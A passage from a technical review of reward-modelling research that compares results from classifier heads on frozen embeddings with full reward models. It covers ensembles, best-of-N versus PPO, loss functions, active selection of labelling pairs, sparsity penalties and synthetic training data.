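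Embedding the same responses with several language models would restore the missing variety, but would require one GPU pass per model. It would also allow a direct test of transfer. Eisenstein and colleagues have published all 15 of their pretrained models. A researcher could train five small heads on embeddings from one of these models, train another five each on embeddings from a different model of the same size, and check whether the second ensemble outperforms the first by as much as in the experiment with full reward models.

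### Stored responses and reinforcement learning

Another limit of the workflow comes from the stored responses rather than the embeddings, so it would apply to full reward models too. Stored responses allow best-of-N tests but not reinforcement learning, which leads the language model to write responses it would rarely have written before. The reward model's training data contains few examples like these, so its errors on them can be much larger.

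Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far a method has moved from the original model. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-N it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 for N = 500 and 8.4 for N = 12,500. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-N. In their runs, the larger judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising, most often with single reward models.

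The two tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same research question. The table shows how often Coste and colleagues' ensembles beat a single reward model when 25% of the labels were wrong.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-12,500, mean | Best-of-12,500, uncertainty-weighted | PPO, mean | PPO, uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
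| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In the best-of-N results, averaging appears to provide most of the benefit. Under PPO, averaging the small reward models was no better than using one of them, while both conservative rules helped. The worst-case rule won 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as uncertainty weighting. So conservative scoring may matter under PPO, but that test can't be run on stored responses.

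Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied the relation between the two uses with many more reward models in *RewardBench 2*. In their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. They then trained language models by PPO with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similarly good language models, so beyond a moderate level, a higher benchmark score brought little further gain.

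PPO did give much worse results when the reward model came from a different line of models than the language model being trained, or when it had learned from a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly for this reason. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. This matters for Sun and colleagues' datasets, in which Gemma 2B supplies the embeddings for responses by LLaMA3 8B. If that mismatch harms reinforcement learning, best-of-500 may not reveal it.

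Best-of-N has a theoretical argument in its favour. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward any method could reach at a given KL divergence. In their tests on summaries and safety, best-of-N came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. Best-of-N is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an ideal form of reinforcement learning, but not for the algorithms developers use.

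Their mathematics also offers a way to get more out of stored responses. The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the original model with its responses reweighted, each in proportion to e^(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score and λ the strength of the penalty. For one prompt, the expected golden score after such training is therefore approximately

Σ (golden score × e^(r/λ)) / Σ e^(r/λ)

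summed over the stored responses. A researcher could calculate this from Sun and colleagues' data without training a language model, and lower λ step by step to look for over-optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed up to 1,000 responses per prompt for a stable estimate, and more when the penalty was weak. With 500 responses, the method would work for mild and moderate optimisation. At very small λ nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring response, and the estimate is simply the best-of-500 result again.

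## Findings on loss functions, label selection and data

The ensemble experiment repeated a known result, while two companion studies use stored embeddings to look for new ones. Sun, Shen and Ton asked which training loss works best and which responses annotators should compare. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, asked which pairs to label first. Neither study repeats its comparisons with full reward models, so the most direct evidence on whether such findings carry over to them comes from two other papers, which tested the same methods with both a frozen language model and a trained one.

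### A classifier instead of the Bradley-Terry loss

Best-of-N uses a reward model only to find the highest-scoring response. If the true rewards of three responses are 1, 2 and 4, a reward model that scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 90 still selects the best one. So does any reward model whose scores are a strictly increasing function of the true rewards, even if the preference probabilities calculated from those scores are badly wrong.

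Bradley-Terry training is meant to learn the probability that one response beats another, as well as their order. Sun, Shen and Ton therefore tried a simpler method. They split each labelled pair, marked the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict that label from a single embedding. If the classifier gives a response a probability q of being a winner, its reward is log(q / (1 − q)). The classifier isn't shown which response the winner beat, so a mediocre response that met a poor one counts as a winner. Over many pairs, good responses still win more often than bad ones.

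The argument from ranking does not extend to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ). With λ = 1, scoring 2 points higher makes this factor 7.4 times as large, and scoring 4 points higher makes it 55 times as large. Two reward models can therefore train a language model differently even if they always agree on the best response.

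The experiment used responses from six language models: the three in the position paper, and a version of each fine-tuned on demonstrations written by GPT-4. The full design was

6 language models × 2 tasks × 3 ways of pairing responses × 6 error rates × 3 reward models × 4 label counts × 5 seeds = 12,960 runs

The three reward models were an MLP with the Bradley-Terry loss, an MLP trained as a classifier, and a LightGBM classifier. With 40,000 labels, the classifiers' performance fell less than the Bradley-Terry model's as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. At a fixed, fairly high error rate (β = 1), the classifiers did better at every label count from 5,000 to 40,000. They also generally did better on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

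The classifiers' lead is somewhat surprising, since labels from simulated Bradley-Terry annotators should favour the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun, Shen and Ton don't test an explanation. They used one default configuration throughout and say tuning would very likely improve the results. A Bradley-Terry model with stronger regularisation might be less affected by wrong labels, which would change the 10% threshold. The threshold could also change in a full reward model, which fits labelling errors more easily.

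They also prove that a Bradley-Terry MLP converges to the true reward, up to a constant, as labels accumulate. The proof assumes that the embedding contains everything that determines the true reward. The guarantee is also weak in practice. The main term in the error bound shrinks like n^(−a/(a + d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the length of the embedding, and a is a number that grows with the smoothness of the true reward. With d = 2,048 and a = 2, ten times as many labels reduce this term by only 0.2%.

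### Comparing responses to different prompts

Neither the Bradley-Terry model nor the classifier requires both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt, so Sun, Shen and Ton also drew pairs at random from the whole dataset, with a different prompt for each response. Reward models trained on these pairs did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

Their explanation is that the scores of responses to different prompts lie further apart, which makes the better response easier to identify. In their bell-curve example with β = 1, 67.5% of labels for same-prompt pairs are correct. If average scores also vary between prompts as much as scores vary within a prompt, the variance doubles for pairs from different prompts, and about 72.5% of their labels are correct.

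Two artificial datasets support this explanation. In one, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the selected responses, but comparing across prompts helped a great deal. In the other, each pair consisted of the best and worst responses, and comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common.

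This finding is more likely to transfer than the one about classifiers, because the improvement is partly in the labels, which a full reward model would also learn from. Human labels might not improve, though. The simulated annotator's choices depend only on the gap between two golden scores, while a person would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a passable news summary.

The golden scores may not settle such questions either. If a reward model learns only from same-prompt pairs, adding a different constant to its scores for each prompt leaves its training loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine how responses to different prompts compare. Shen and colleagues argue that cross-prompt comparison makes sense if a single reward function covers all prompts and people judge by it. They concede that this function might change so abruptly between prompts that what a model learns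 from one doesn't apply to another.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Human labels are expensive, so it matters which pairs people label. Shen and colleagues simulated labelling in rounds. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed 22,500 same-prompt pairs from the stored responses, and kept 20,000 of these as candidates. A selection method then chose 125 to 1,000 of the candidates to label, and they retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

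They compared eight methods. The two that did best come from the classical statistics of experimental design and rely on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of observations determines a model's parameters. The final layer of the reward model is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the features Φ that the layer below produces. For the weights of this final layer, the Fisher information is the matrix

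I = Σ p(1 − p) × (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) (Φ(A) − Φ(B))ᵀ

summed over the labelled pairs, where p is the probability that A wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.05 when p = 0.95. If the features differ equally in both cases, an evenly matched pair is therefore worth about five times as much as a pair with a near-certain winner.

But evenly matched responses often have similar features, and then there is little to learn from comparing them. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature with weight 1, and two responses differ in it by d. The information is then p(1 − p) × d²:

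| Difference d | Probability p that A wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The best pair has a likely winner but some remaining doubt. Entropy sampling, a rival method, picks the pairs with p closest to 0.5, so in this example it would choose the useless pair in the first row. Another rival method picks the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward, so it would choose pairs with too little doubt about the winner.

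With many features, the pairs should also differ from one another. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal design, which means choosing the set of pairs with the largest determinant of I. For example, with two features and two pairs, both with p = 0.5, the determinant is 0 if both pairs differ only in the first feature, because the labels give no information about the second. If one pair differs by 1 in the first feature only and the other by 1 in the second only, the determinant is 0.0625. There are too many sets to try them all, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much each candidate pair contributes to the determinant of the whole pool and take the highest contributors. A second version also counts the information in earlier labels.

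Both versions gave better rank correlations and best-of-500 scores than the other methods, with less variation between runs. This held for both tasks, for responses from all three language models, and for pairs from different prompts. The two methods also worked better with small batches, which require retraining the reward model more often. This takes minutes with an MLP. Collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 125 requires 80 rounds of training, which would take roughly two days on a V100 for Gemma 2B with LoRA, judging by the position paper's timing test.

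D-optimal design could work with a full reward model, since that also ends in a linear layer. But training changes the layers below, so a pair that looks informative under the current features may be less so after the next round. An MLP's hidden features also change during training, but the embedding they are computed from stays the same. Shen and colleagues suspect that their method works because embeddings are already close to features on which the reward depends linearly. They list its reliance on a good embedding model as a limitation, and leave open whether reward modelling should start from the embedding or from an earlier stage.

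### Methods tried both ways

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that people's preferences depend on only a few of an embedding's features. They add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the final layer's weights, which pushes most of these weights to zero. Their theory assumes fixed features and n comparisons. If only k of d features matter, the best achievable error falls from the order of d/n to the order of k log(d/k)/n. With d = 2,048 and k = 100, that is about a sevenfold reduction, ignoring constants.

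On Llama-3.2-1B with human preference data, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% when the language model was frozen, and it helped at every sample size tested. The gain was much smaller when the whole model was trained. In that setting, the penalty raised accuracy on the same dataset from 66.8% to 67.7%, and by 0.8 to 1.3 points in all six tests across three base models and two datasets.

The two settings also differed in tuning and training set size. Yao and colleagues used a fixed formula to set the penalty's strength for the frozen model, but for full training they tried 13 strengths and reported the one with the highest average accuracy, which probably inflates the result. The frozen tests included training sets of 800 and 3,200 pairs, out of a dataset of 76,300, and this kind of penalty helps most when data is scarce.

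There is also reason to expect a smaller gain from full training, because a trainable language model can make its features ten times larger and the final weights ten times smaller, which leaves every score unchanged and cuts the penalty by 90%. Fixed features can't be rescaled this way. Yao and colleagues don't test whether this rescaling explains the difference.

In *Less is Enough* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues compare ways of having a language model write training data. Their method, FAC Synthesis, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that occur in a reference dataset but not in the current training data, then generates examples that contain them. They trained reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with about 300 examples from each method. In one version they trained only a scoring head on the frozen model, and in the other they also used LoRA. The table shows average accuracy on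 RewardBench for the seven methods they tested both ways. The model scored 62.9% without this training.

| Method | Head only | Rank | LoRA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC Synthesis | 74.8% | 1 | 76.2% | 1 |
| SynAlign | 71.9% | 2 | 70.7% | 5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 71.7% | 3 | 72.6% | 3 |
| SAO | 70.6% | 4 | 69.0% | 6 |
| Magpie | 70.2% | 5 | 72.8% | 2 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 69.9% | 6 | 70.7% | 4 |
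| Evol-Instruct | 64.8% | 7 | 66.0% | 7 |

The best and worst methods are the same in both versions, and FAC Synthesis leads the runner-up by a similar margin (2.9 points with the head only, 3.5 with LoRA). Among the five methods in between, only four of the ten pairs rank in the same order in both versions, about what chance would produce. These five score within 2 points of each other with the head only, and all pairs of methods further apart than that rank in the same order under LoRA.

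Some of the reshuffling is probably noise in the LoRA results. Standard deviations for these five methods range from 0.9 to 2.4 points with LoRA, against 0.1 to 0.6 with the head only. The smaller spread with the head only supports the position paper's claim that small models give more repeatable results. But repeatable results can still put the methods in the wrong order, and part of the difference between the two versions is systematic. For all seven methods, LoRA raised accuracy on ordinary chat and lowered it on reasoning. Magpie's chat score, for example, rose from 79% to 94%, while its reasoning score fell from 71% to 66%.

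One large gap reversed when LoRA replaced head-only training. Li, Wu and colleagues also trained on the full human-labelled dataset. Training only the head on this data gave 64.7%, below all seven synthetic methods and 7.3 points below SynAlign. LoRA gave 71.2%, slightly above SynAlign and three of the other methods. The LoRA figure comes from their main results because their detailed LoRA table repeats the head-only row. A researcher who used only the frozen model would have concluded that a few hundred synthetic examples are much better than the full human dataset. The reversal fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuned models gain more from additional data, so findings about the amount of data are unlikely to transfer from frozen to fine-tuned models.

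The same paper includes a toxicity classifier, trained with the head only and with LoRA. FAC Synthesis came first again, improving on the untrained starting point by 10.2 points with the head only and 23.6 with LoRA. SynAlign, which had dropped three places in reward modelling, rose from sixth to second here. The size of an effect on a frozen model is therefore a poor guide to its size after fine-tuning, which can be smaller, as with Yao and colleagues' penalty, or more than twice as large, as with FAC Synthesis.

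Some questions cannot be studied on stored embeddings. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that have a linear head to implicit reward models, which derive the reward from the probability that the language model assigns to a response. They trained both kinds in full, starting from six language models. The implicit kind relied more on exact wording and was less accurate when responses were paraphrased or translated, though it did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. Sun and colleagues' files could not have been used for this comparison, because they store one vector per response, which does not contain the word probabilities that an implicit reward model needs.

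Razin and colleagues' explanation gives some support to work on embeddings. In a model with a linear head, raising the score of one response also tends to raise the scores of others with similar internal vectors, even if they use different words. The same is true of a linear head on fixed embeddings. After one training step on a pair A and B, the score of a third response C changes in proportion to f(C) · (f(A) − f(B)), where f(X) is the embedding of response X. Razin and colleagues prove that reward models with a linear head can generalise to unseen words when the vectors are well structured, and their experiments with full training are consistent with this explanation.

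### Simulated annotators

Both companion studies take their labels from a golden reward model, which probably makes fixed embeddings look better than they would with human labels. A golden reward model is itself built on a language model, so its scores depend on features that a language model represents, and another language model's embedding is likely to contain them too. Human preferences may depend on features that the embedding lacks. Yao and colleagues' frozen model learned from human choices, so their result at least doesn't depend on this overlap between language models.

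The way Sun, Shen and Ton add labelling errors is a separate problem. They justify the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each annotator judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two such biases is random, with a logistic distribution. Biases that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, don't fit this assumption. They push many labels in the same wrong direction, and averaging or a more robust loss might not correct them.

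The formula also doesn't account for careless annotators. With β = 1, it predicts that an annotator picks the wrong response in only 0.7% of pairs with a score gap of 5. If the annotator also guesses at random 10% of the time, the error rate for these pairs rises to 5.6%. The ranking of the loss functions could depend on such errors, because they affect the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. D-optimal design has the same problem, since its factor p(1 − p) is correct only for annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

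A researcher could test these objections by replacing the formula and retraining everything. Sun, Shen and Ton estimate that repeating all their runs would take 50 hours on a 128-core server, or less than 10 hours with a single seed.

### One embedding model

Sun, Shen and Ton generated responses with six language models but embedded them all with Gemma 2B. Shen and colleagues don't name their embedding model. The choice of base model matters a great deal for full reward models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that a better choice can improve performance by up to 14% over the most common one. Malik and colleagues found differences even among versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Reward models built on any version trained further after pretraining beat those built on the original, and Meta's instruction-tuned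 version did best.

If a better base model raised all scores equally, the order of the methods would not change and the companion findings would still hold. The evidence on this is mixed. Yao and colleagues' penalty helped by a similar amount on all three of their base models, but in Li, Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiments, the best source of features for generating data depended on the model being trained. Llama features worked best for training Mistral and Qwen models, and Mistral features worked best for training Llama.

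Repeating the comparison of loss functions with a second embedding model would take about 192 hours on a V100 to create new embeddings for 12 settings, then another two days for the CPU runs. If the threshold stayed at about 10% wrong labels, it would be less likely to be specific to Gemma 2B. Finding out whether it also applies to full reward models would still require training them with both losses.
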